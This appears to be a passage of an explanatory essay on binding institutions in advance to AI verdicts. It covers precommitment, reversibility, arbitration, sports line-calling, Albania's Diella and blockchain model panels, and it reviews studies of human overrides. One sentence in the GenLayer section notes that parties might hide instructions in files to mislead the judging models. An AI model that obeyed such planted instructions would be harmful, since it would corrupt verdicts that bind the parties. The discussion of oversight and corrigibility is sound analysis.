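# Binding institutions in advance to AI verdicts, and keeping the commitment reversible

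## What does it mean to bind an institution to an AI's verdict in advance?

An institution binds itself to an AI's verdict in advance when it commits to do what an AI system decides before it knows the decision. The verdict may settle a dispute, an application or a choice of policy. This is a newer form of a commitment that institutions often make. Two companies name an arbitrator in their contract before any dispute arises, and a government accepts the jurisdiction of a court that may later rule against it.

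Suppose a city council has to rule on about 200 disputed building permits a year. In one case, a homeowner on Mill Lane wants to add a third storey, the neighbour says it will darken her kitchen, and the planning officers disagree, so the councillors have to decide. These cases are slow and make enemies, and some of the applicants are councillors' friends. In January, the council resolves to accept one AI system's decision on every disputed permit from March onward, and the resolution specifies the system and its version. To bind itself in advance, the council has to make this commitment before it knows how the cases will be decided. If it waited for the verdict on Mill Lane and then agreed with it, it would be taking advice without committing to anything.

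The council has decided how it will decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such choices second-order decisions, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out their list of strategies for making them. The paper classes relying on an AI recommendation as delegation, which means handing the decision to another party. The council's promise combines delegation with a rule, because it settles in advance that every case of a certain kind will go to the system. It therefore has the usual fault of rules, which cover some cases where the reasons for them don't apply and miss others where they do. The obvious alternative on the same list is the small step, which means making a narrow, reversible decision now and putting off the larger question. For example, the council could try the system on ten garage extensions before deciding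 whether to commit to it.

### Ulysses at the mast

Precommitment means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When the song starts, he signals to them to untie him. They add more rope and row on, then release him once the ship is out of earshot.

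The political theorist Jon Elster turned the story into a definition, which *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) restates. Let A be the set of options an agent would have later if she did nothing now, and B the set she will have if she acts. She commits herself when B is a proper subset of A (everything in B is in A, and something in A is missing from B) and when binding herself is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later without it. Taken literally, this definition fits ropes better than penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a softer example, in which a worker joins an automatic pension scheme with a penalty for withdrawals and a month's notice to quit. She can still spend the money, but it will seldom be worth her while. Most commitments a council can make are of this softer kind. A majority of councillors can always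 vote to defy the system, but having made the promise, they face greater consequences for doing so, in lawsuits, lost votes or lost trust.

One purpose of binding oneself in advance is to protect against one's own later weakness, but Verbeek cautions that expecting a change of mind isn't enough to justify it. In Verbeek's example, eleven-year-old Mark finds girls repellent and foresees that in a few years he won't. He would be silly to take a vow now, because what is good for him will really have changed, and he has no reason to distrust his later judgment. Ulysses does have such a reason. A council is in Ulysses' position if it expects to judge badly when considering a donor's extension six weeks before an election. It is in Mark's position if it expects a housing shortage to change its view of third storeys. Councillors will describe both changes of mind in the same words, which makes them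 hard to tell apart. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, poses this difficulty as a question for graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, sides with the earlier Ulysses where AI is concerned, and wants decision makers who know their own limits to pre-commit to defer.

The other purpose is to make a promise credible to someone else. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so the buyer can't credibly refuse to pay more. He can change this by making an irrevocable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by giving up his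 freedom to pay more. Schelling applies the same logic to a corporation's "right" to be sued, which lets it borrow because nobody would lend to a company they couldn't sue. He also describes instructors at Yale, who could not change a course grade once they had recorded it and so could not give in to students who threatened or pleaded. The council could want the same protection from developers. It could also want homeowners to believe that a favourable verdict will stand, so that they are willing to pay an architect.

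The two purposes call for different people to hold the power to release the council from its commitment. If the council fears its own weakness, somebody who is not subject to the temptation should hold it, as the crew did. If the council has made a promise to applicants, they can safely hold it, since they would lose by a release. If the council is holding out against a developer, the developer should not hold it. A ten-year promise also mostly binds councillors who have not yet been elected. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding for a similar reason.

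### A scale of bindingness

Suppose the system refuses the third storey on Mill Lane. What happens next depends on the terms of the promise, which can run from very loose to very tight:

1. Advice. The councillors read the refusal alongside the officers' report and the neighbour's letter, and vote as they please.
2. Follow or explain. They may still grant the storey, but they have to publish their reasons for departing from the verdict.
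3. Default unless overridden. The refusal takes effect after fourteen days unless a majority votes to override it, that is, decides not to follow a verdict that would otherwise bind. Doing nothing now means refusing.
4. Interim-binding. The refusal holds, and the homeowner may not build, until a planning tribunal looks at the case afresh.
5. Final, with narrow review. Nobody reopens the merits. A court can annul the verdict only on a few grounds, for instance that the system ruled on a question nobody had put to it.
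6. Self-executing. The system enters the refusal in the city's permit register itself, and no clerk has to act.
7. Entrenched. The promise sits in the city charter, and only a two-thirds vote followed by a referendum can take it out.

At the first three steps the council still makes the final decision. Judges who oversee high-risk decision-support systems under the European Union's AI Act are in a similar position. *Judicial involvement in human oversight of high-risk decision support systems* describes them as reviewing each output and choosing whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. Philosophers who ask how far to believe an AI system mostly discuss cases of this kind too. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" account, on which the system's output is weighed alongside other reasons rather than replacing them. A binding verdict overrides those other reasons,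 at least for the purpose of action. A councillor may be convinced that the system is wrong about Mill Lane and still have to refuse the storey. So even if the system is accurate enough to deserve belief, a promise to obey it needs a further argument, from weakness or from credibility.

The model for the interim-binding step is British construction law. Under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, a party to a construction contract can send a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply with the decision, even if they plan to challenge it, until a court, an arbitrator or an agreement between the parties finally settles the dispute. The parties may also agree to treat the adjudicator's decision as final.

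The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) illustrate the next two steps up. Parties can write these rules into contracts about cryptoassets and smart contracts (agreements that a computer program carries out). An arbitrator's award under the rules is final, with no appeal on a point of law and no challenge except those that the Arbitration Act 1996 permits. The rules also provide for an "automatic dispute resolution process", in which a person, a panel or an "artificial intelligence agent" makes a decision that takes effect directly within the digital system and legally binds the parties. According to the accompanying guidance, however, parties may still want arbitrators to settle whether such a process worked as intended.

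The numbering makes the scale look more strictly ordered than it is. Self-execution concerns whether a person must act for a verdict to take effect, and a self-executing verdict can still be easy to correct. For example, a system could issue a permit at midnight that a clerk may cancel at nine. Entrenchment makes a commitment hard to undo, however little the commitment requires. A charter could entrench only a duty to ask the system for advice.

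### Undoing a verdict, ending the promise

Case reversibility is the ability to undo a single verdict, such as the refusal on Mill Lane, while arrangement reversibility is the ability to end or change the commitment to obey verdicts.

Either can exist without the other. Suppose the charter entrenches the scheme, but any applicant can have a tribunal rehear a permit within six weeks. Every verdict can then be corrected, but the council is stuck with the system. Suppose instead that the scheme rests on an ordinary resolution, which the council can repeal at its next meeting, within a month, but every verdict is final as soon as the system delivers it. Repeal would not give the Mill Lane homeowner a third storey, or restore a Georgian terrace if the system had wrongly allowed someone to pull it down.

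A right to a rehearing and the power to change or drop the system also guard against different harms. Suppose the system decides 200 disputed permits a year and gets one in twenty wrong, or ten a year. A right to a rehearing helps with the errors that somebody notices and can afford to contest. It does little about a bias that runs through all 200 verdicts, such as undervaluing daylight, because each verdict looks defensible on its own. The council needs to be able to change or drop the system to deal with that bias. If leaving takes two years' notice, the system will issue another 400 verdicts in the meantime, with twenty errors at the same rate.

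Arguments about handing large powers to AI depend mostly on whether the arrangement can be reversed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do not treat delegation alone as a loss of human control, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. That seems right, though it depends on what counts as "effective".

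### Advice that nobody dares refuse

The terms of a commitment determine whether an AI's verdict is formally binding, but people may treat even an advisory verdict as binding. A commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology describes this pressure on social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare and housing. The algorithm's output is formally advice, but social workers who override it are blamed for ignoring the data if a tragedy follows, and those who follow it are blamed if it discriminates. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that officials may follow a computer's recommendation to reduce their own responsibility, or may "rubber stamp" it because they lack time, context or skill. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that lack of time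 is a particular problem when an institution bought the system to save time. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports earlier research finding that some of the pressure comes from social discomfort at disagreeing with a machine that gives reasons.

So a council could treat its system's verdicts as advice for years and find that no planning officer has departed from one since an officer who did ended up in the newspaper. In one respect this is worse than an open promise to follow the verdicts, because nobody builds an appeal route against advice. The Mill Lane homeowner would face a verdict that is final in practice and that no tribunal has power to review. The reverse can also happen, when a verdict is binding on paper but the city never sends an inspector to enforce it. Counting departures does not show which situation a council is in, since officers might follow two hundred verdicts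 out of two hundred because they are frightened or because the system is good.

### Institutional corrigibility

An institution therefore needs more than a right of exit. It also needs institutional corrigibility, a working capacity to turn a well-founded objection into a changed decision or rule. Tran (2026) gives the fullest account in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how public bodies keep control of technology they depend on. Tran calls this capacity "authoritative corrigibility" and divides it into four parts: a route for recording the relevant evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that is itself open to review, and practical powers to carry out the response.

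Suppose the system approves a basement flat on Weir Street, and a resident can show that it relied on a flood map the water authority has since withdrawn. She needs somewhere to file the new map, and it has to reach people who can act on it. On Tran's account, an advisory panel that never gets through to whoever controls the contract does not count, however alert it is. The people who can act must give her reasons that someone else can examine, and they must be able to stop the building work or make the supplier change the map. If any of these is missing, her objection goes no further. Even with all of them, she may not win. Tran allows that an institution may hear a challenge, keep its system and still be corrigible, provided it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision. A change of course does not prove corrigibility either, since a council may drop a supplier because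 the price went up.

Tran pairs this with "retained option value", the practical room to change course after an institution has committed its resources, and uses two hypothetical hospitals to distinguish them. In one, an oversight committee can order the suspension of a system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. In the other, switching would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a substantiated challenge. The council could end up like the first hospital. After five years, the officers who used to judge disputed permits may have retired or moved on. The council could still repeal the arrangement in one evening's vote, but nobody competent would be left to decide 200 files a year. Tran therefore treats a contractual right to terminate as weak evidence that exit is feasible, and gives more weight to a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and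 staff who still know the work, all of which cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The account is conceptual, and Tran's own survey of published national indicators leaves largely unmeasured how correction and exit work in practice, so it offers a standard for institutions but no record yet of how many meet it.

### The price of an easy exit

Corrigibility and precommitment conflict. Schelling observed that the mere availability of an "out" weakens a negotiator's commitment, and that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less believable. If the council can override verdicts by simple majority, the donor who wants an extension will lobby for a majority just as he did before, and the promise will have changed little beyond the paperwork. But if the council has no override, the flat on Weir Street goes ahead even though the verdict relied on the wrong flood map.

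This is hard because the donor and the resident both come to the council after the verdict with an objection and an explanation of why this case is different. The council made its promise to keep itself from listening to the donor, but a corrigible council has to be able to listen to the resident. Schelling makes a commitment credible by leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion when it is time to act, whereas Tran requires a responsible authority that examines evidence and responds to it, which is hard to do without judgment.

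An institution can, to some extent, bind itself and still keep a way out. Ulysses' crew did untie him, but on a condition that they could check for themselves and that his pleading could not bring about. An exit weakens a promise most when the person bound by the promise, or anyone pressuring that person, can use it at will. An outsider can check whether the water authority has withdrawn a map, but nobody can check in the same way whether a donor's extension is a special case. But many honest objections are also hard to check. A planner who thinks the system undervalues daylight may be right and have no document to prove it. If the council excludes her objection in order to exclude the donor's, it protects its credibility but accepts some wrong verdicts.

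## Where do AI verdicts already bind, and how firmly?

Machine verdicts bind most firmly in professional sport, where a camera system can call a tennis ball out and the player has nobody to appeal to. Questions in arbitration and government are harder to settle by measurement, and a person still takes the step that makes a decision binding. Some of the best-known systems have decided very little so far.

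### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit, has administered private arbitration in the United States since 1926. In November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The developers trained the system on the AAA's own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500.

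Suppose a drywall subcontractor believes a general contractor owes her $18,000 for extra work. Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she files online, pays $2,500 and agrees to the process. The contractor then has ten business days to agree too. If he refuses, she gets her money back, and if their contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the association's ordinary procedures. A contract that merely names the association's rules does not opt anyone in to the AI process, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

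If the contractor agrees, the two sides take turns submitting their statements, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's national roster, so it selects the person who will check its draft. The rules don't specify how it chooses, though a random draw would be harmless. If a party objects to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias, the software selects a replacement.

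The software next summarises each side's claims, evidence and law, and the parties check the summaries. The subcontractor might point out that the software has described a change order as unsigned when her exhibit shows a signature. Her comment goes to the human arbitrator. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the software then sets out the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each one, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The parties do not see the list of issues, the analysis or the draft.

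The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After it is issued, either side has ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not revisit anything else. The subcontractor can therefore have the award fixed if she receives $1,800 because somebody dropped a zero, but the rules give her no way to reopen it if she receives that amount because the software misread the change order and the arbitrator didn't notice. The contractor can then ask a court to enter judgment on the award.

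### Whose verdict is it?

When the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator drafts an award, the draft is advice to a human arbitrator, who need not give reasons for departing from it. The parties are bound by the award the human signs, which is final and subject to only narrow review. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) states that every award "remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's".

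The rules are worded a little differently. By choosing the process, the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. Checking a decision for mistakes is a different task from deciding a case from the file. The human arbitrator also has a few days, a small claim and a finished draft, which are the conditions under which planning officers might stop departing from their system's advice. The National Law Review lists over-reliance by arbitrators as one concern.

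The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would be interested to know, in each case, whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. That information would help, although a high rate of confirmation could result from passive arbitrators as well as from good AI drafts. A better test would be to give the same file to a second arbitrator who never sees the AI's draft, and compare the two awards.

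Some of the software's faults affect the value of the human review. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list a fix for a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before completing their required feedback on the key issues. Another fault had let the software use its analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. A third had set new filings to a binding award by default, and users now have to choose the type of award. Four known problems remained after the release. Parties might receive duplicate emails, the analysis of the key issues or the case summary might fail to appear, and a summary page could wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on that page without reading the file might miss the error.

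### A small docket and a simulator

By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI Arbitrator had not yet issued an award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes this partly to the need for both parties to agree to use it, either before or after a dispute begins. Agreement is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because a contractor who owes money has little reason to speed up a ruling that it must pay. It would be easier to get in advance, when neither side knows which of them will want a fast ruling. But the rules also call for the respondent's agreement after the claim arrives, and they don't specify what happens if a respondent who agreed in the contract then refuses.

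The small docket also limits how far the advertised savings can be trusted. The association currently says the system takes 20–25% less time and costs 35–45% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration. It gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the system opened to the public, and said then that they came from early testing. They are therefore estimates from testing and do not show what parties have saved in real disputes.

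The system's scope has grown faster than its track record. In May 2026, according to the National Law Review, it took only construction claims of up to $25,000, so the filing cost was a tenth of the largest possible claim. The association planned to add the many, often small, disputes between health insurers and providers. It has since opened the system to two-party commercial cases, still on documents only. The July release notes limit it to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. No court had ruled on an AI-assisted award by May, and whether a court would enforce an award that no human had signed is a further question.

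The association also sells a version in which no human arbitrator takes part. It announced the Resolution Simulator in March 2026, and the American Arbitration Association (2026) describes it as using the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. One party uploads its own side of a construction dispute and receives a simulated decision, which binds nobody. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns against confusing the two products. The difference between them is instructive: the association lets the software's decision go out without an arbitrator's review only where nothing follows from it. (Parties to a real case can also ask for a non-binding award, but a human arbitrator still issues that one, and neither side may cite it as evidence elsewhere.)

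According to Quinn Emanuel, the association hopes that trying the simulator will make parties less sceptical of the real process. Trying it may also weaken their commitment, because a subcontractor who has run her case through the same reasoning already has a fair idea of the draft award and can opt in only when the simulation favours her. The simulation lacks the contractor's evidence and the human arbitrator's revisions, so its forecast is imperfect. But if both sides run it and see the same likely result, they have more reason to settle than to arbitrate.

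### Line calls and strike zones

Tennis first used cameras to review line judges' calls. From 2006, players at some large tournaments could challenge a call and have it settled by Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras. Players were allowed a limited number of wrong challenges in each set. With live electronic line calling, the system makes every call as the ball lands, a recorded voice announces it, and players have nothing left to challenge. Wimbledon adopted this in 2025, replacing about 300 line judges.

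On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court at Wimbledon. At four games all in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball long, and no call came. The umpire stopped play, telephoned the officials who ran the line-calling system and learned that it had not tracked the ball. He ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the point and then the game, but won the match. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, found that an operator had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court, and that the system had missed three calls in that game.

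Wimbledon's rules provided for such a failure. If the system made no call, the umpire was to make it, and if he could not, the players were to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova said afterwards that the umpire had told her he too saw the ball go out. If so, he knew enough to give her the game and had the authority to do it, but he did not. People may fail to use a reserve power that they almost never need. The club responded by stopping operators from switching off the tracking by hand, which makes the same failure less likely but does not make umpires readier to step in.

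In that case the verdict was missing, but a player who thinks the system has made a wrong call also has no remedy. At the Madrid Open in April 2025, the system called a ball in, but Alexander Zverev believed the mark it had left in the clay showed it was out. Umpires used to climb down and inspect such marks, but under electronic calling they don't. When Zverev photographed the mark with his phone, the umpire gave him a warning for unsportsmanlike conduct. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because a ball skids and its mark can mislead. Still, no official had the power to consider what Zverev took to be plain physical evidence.

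Major League Baseball, by contrast, kept the umpire as the first judge of balls and strikes for its 2026 season. The batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call by tapping his cap or helmet, but must do so immediately and without help from the dugout. A camera system compares the path of the pitch with a strike zone scaled to the batter's height, and the stadium screen shows the result, which is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

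In the league's spring-training trial of 2025, players challenged about four calls a game, and the cameras overturned 617 of 1,182, or 52%. The rate in the top minor league that year was also close to half. Umpires' overall error rate can't be read from these figures, because players choose which calls to contest, and the limit on failed challenges makes them choose carefully. Batters let roughly 150 pitches a game go by, so the two or so calls overturned are little more than 1% of the total. The rate does show that players are far from certain even about the calls they pick, which is some evidence that the cameras add information and don't simply confirm what everyone on the field could see.

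Baseball's minor leagues had also tried letting cameras call every pitch, but Major League Baseball chose a challenge system instead. So a sport that uses a machine to review challenged calls does not have to follow tennis in automating every call.

In both sports, where the ball landed is a physical fact, and engineers can test a camera system against it thousands of times before anyone relies on it. They can't test a system in the same way on the questions a planning council or an arbitrator decides, such as whether a contractor's delay was reasonable. The success of line calling is therefore good evidence that people will accept a final machine verdict on a question of measurement, but weaker evidence that they will accept one on other kinds of question.

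### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He said that Diella would take over decisions on tenders step by step and that this would make them free of corruption. If a government did let an AI system award public contracts, it would be the most consequential case of an institution binding itself to AI verdicts.

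The president's decree was much narrower than the announcement. It made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and it gave software no power to award contracts. Albania's constitution has no provision for a minister who is not a person. At the time, the government did not explain what human oversight Diella would have or how a losing bidder might contest its assessment.

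Diella had been working since January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped citizens find services and obtain official documents but gave no verdicts. Under the 2025 decree, its role in procurement is to advise officials who remain legally responsible, which puts it at the bottom of the scale. It would move up only if a law or regulation obliged a contracting authority to accept its ranking of the bids. The evidence for that would be the text of the obligation and a tender decided under it, rather than Diella's cabinet title.

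Officials may still find Diella's advice hard to reject, since the prime minister has publicly promised that it will make tenders free of corruption.

### Verdicts that move the money

A blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, can enforce a verdict automatically. The GenLayer project builds smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that use language models to reach verdicts. Suppose a client and a designer lock $2,000 into such a contract, which will pay the designer if her logo fits the written brief. An ordinary smart contract could not judge whether the logo fits. In GenLayer's design, one computer on the network, the leader, puts the question to a language model and proposes an answer. A small panel of other computers, each running a model its operator chose, then votes on whether the answer is acceptable. If a majority agrees, the network provisionally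 accepts it.

During the appeal window that follows, anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can post a bond to have a larger panel reconsider the question. The appellant loses the bond if the appeal fails, and each further appeal brings in a still larger panel. When the window closes without a successful appeal, the verdict becomes final and the contract pays out automatically, so no clerk or bank can block the payment.

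The case for larger panels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. If each model is right 80% of the time, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 99%. But independence is doubtful here, because language models learn from much of the same text and tend to make some of the same mistakes. If all eleven misread the brief in the same way, the appeal will confirm the error. If the models always fail together, the large panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model. The designer can appeal, which tennis players cannot, but only to more judges of the same kind. Even if a human reader would see the mistake at once, no human takes part unless the parties write one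 into their contract.

The project ran this procedure on test networks in 2025, with tokens that had no market value. Such trials can show that the voting and payments work, but they show little about how people behave when they could profit from misleading the models, for example by hiding instructions in a file the panel has to read.

### Undoing a call and leaving the system

The systems differ in who can undo a single verdict and who can end the arrangement.

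| System | Force of the machine's verdict | Undoing one verdict | Ending the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA AI Arbitrator | Advice to a human, whose signed award is final | Freely before signature; afterwards only slips, or a court on narrow grounds | The parties can withdraw a case together |
| Tennis line calling | Final, takes effect at once | None for a wrong call; the umpire or a replay covers a missing one | Tours and tournaments can change their rules |
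| Baseball challenges | Final once a player challenges | None after the challenge | The league can change its rules |
| Diella, under the 2025 decree | Advice at most | Officials keep the decision | The government can withdraw it |
| GenLayer's design | Self-executing after the appeal window | Appeal to a larger panel, then none on the network | Depends on what powers the contract reserves |

Tennis and baseball lack case reversibility. This is tolerable because a wrong line call usually loses a player only one of a match's many points. A signed AAA award is nearly as hard to undo, and a single error there may lose a party the whole claim. GenLayer's verdicts also lack case reversibility once the appeal window closes. A court might still order the designer to return the $2,000, but she would have to make a new payment because the network would not reverse the old one.

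Only one of these arrangements cannot be reversed, a blockchain contract written so that nobody can amend or cancel it. Even if the client and designer both came to distrust the models, they would still have to wait for the verdict. A party to an AAA case is bound less firmly, but once both sides have opted in, neither can withdraw the case alone unless the association decides that it does not fit the platform. Every public or sporting body in the table can still leave its arrangement by an ordinary decision of its own.

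Some of them could leave more easily than others, however. Baseball's umpires still call every pitch, so the league could drop the cameras and lose only the corrections. Wimbledon would have to find and train line judges again. It could probably do so for now, because the French Open still used line judges in 2025, but that depends on other tournaments continuing to employ them.

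## Why make the verdict binding instead of advisory?

Outside sport, most institutions that consult an AI system keep a person who can reject its answer. There are two main reasons to give that power up. One is that people use it badly, rejecting the system's answers when they are right and accepting them when they are wrong. This reason holds only if the system decides better than the people who would correct it. The other reason, which can hold even if the system doesn't decide better, is that nobody can plan around a verdict that somebody may still overturn.

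### Hard cases that look easy

The first argument, which Himmelreich makes most directly, is that humans are bad at overseeing AI systems, so their oversight does not protect people. He argues that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones. They then see little need for help, and follow the AI's advice least where it would help them most. He concludes that in "some situations" decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, and that third parties may make the commitment for them if they don't.

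Suppose a planning officer opens the Mill Lane file and sees what looks like a routine extension, within the height limit and in matching brick. She doesn't think to check the shadows it would cast in low winter sun. The AI system has calculated them and recommends refusal, but she overrides it with complete confidence. Telling her to defer only in hard cases wouldn't help, because she doesn't know this is one. If Himmelreich is right about this weakness, taking more care won't correct it, but committing in advance to follow the system's verdict might.

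Binding a third party is harder to accept than binding oneself. Ulysses asked to be tied to the mast, but a council that a state government binds to an AI system's verdicts did not ask for this. Somebody would have to show that the council was wrong about its own competence, and the same reasoning on a larger scale would support handing society's largest decisions to AI.

The evidence for the middle of the argument is mixed. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with an AI's help, and those who overrated their own ability relied on the AI significantly less. But this result compares people, while Himmelreich's argument depends on differences between cases. *Guided By AI* (2024) compared an easy and a hard version of a data-exploration task. Participants used about 50% of the AI's suggestions in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, the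 reverse of what his argument might suggest. The effect was small, and participants relied on the AI more in the hard version even though it was less accurate there. Himmelreich could reply that these participants could probably feel that the task was hard, and that his concern is with difficulty people don't notice. A direct test would record how hard each case seemed to the person and how hard it really was, then check whether bad overrides are more common when the two differ.

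People also follow AI advice when it is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants who could see the advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy helped only partly. This weakens the case for advice as a safeguard, but it does not favour binding, since a promise to defer would have committed those people to the wrong answer every time.

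### What overrides have done in the field

The best field evidence on overrides predates today's AI systems and comes from simple scoring tools. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs and introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. After firms adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, in jobs where the median worker lasted 99 days. The researchers counted how often each of 445 managers made an exception, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one had also applied and was not hired.

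Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job 6–7% less time, and these workers did not seem to make up for it by producing more per hour. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. When managers chose a red applicant over green and yellow ones, then hired the green and yellow applicants in a later month, those later hires stayed 12–14% longer than the red one.

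The study was observational, and the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicant had turned the job down. Even at face value, the result shows that bias or error plays a part in exceptions, not that firms should forbid them. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a firm gains from removing discretion when managers are strongly biased and from keeping it when they have good private information. Capping the number of exceptions is a possible compromise.

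*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm added up points for factors such as earlier convictions and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. By law, judges had to predict only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, so the researchers had a fair measure of success.

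The researchers still could not observe what a detained defendant would have done. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everybody with a given score, so those judges' cases show roughly how all defendants with that score would behave if released. The researchers used this to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing as many people as each judge did. Compared with the algorithm's choices, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

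The comparison holds the number of releases fixed, so it tests only the judge's view of who is risky. It is not evidence against a judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends. An institution could therefore bind itself to a system's ranking and let people set the cutoff. Binding only the worst judges would be harder. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify reliably which ones did. The tenth of judges who beat the algorithm had about the same experience, politics and demographics as their colleagues, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

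The 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, suggests that the problem extends well beyond courts and hiring. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to worsen results where the AI was better alone and improve them where the person was. So whether a person should have the last word depends a good deal on who is better at the task, and the average across these experiments doesn't show who is better at deciding building permits.

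### Advice also pushes people

Bail judges seem to feel some of the same pressure to follow advice as social workers who use predictive algorithms. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because it changes the consequences for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if things go wrong.

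*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives this a simple mathematical form. Suppose that wrongly refusing a permit does one unit of harm and wrongly granting it does three. An officer who minimises expected harm should grant the permit if the chance that it is a bad one is at most 1/(1+3), or 25%. Now suppose that the system recommends refusal, and she expects six more units of blame if she grants the permit and it turns out badly. Her threshold falls to 1/(1+3+6), or 10%. If she has visited the site and puts the risk at 15%, she will refuse the permit, although she should grant it by the council's own measure. The council kept her in the process for her knowledge of the site, but the expected blame discourages her from acting on it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the system sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction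 is uncertain, so that the officer uses what she knows.

People also apparently resist an AI's advice because they don't want to look as if they rely on it. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people sort blurred images, with the option of switching to an AI's answer. Half expected a short video call afterwards in which a researcher would review how often they had switched. Those participants switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the others and were 2.7 points less accurate, although their pay depended only on being right.

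A binding verdict removes both pressures, because the officer no longer chooses whether to follow it and so can't be blamed or embarrassed for her choice. This is an advantage, but it also means the decision no longer uses her knowledge of the site. A less drastic option is to ask for her opinion before she sees the system's and have someone else settle any disagreement. Asking first would not be enough by itself, since the people in Almog's experiment also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

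### Asking the person first

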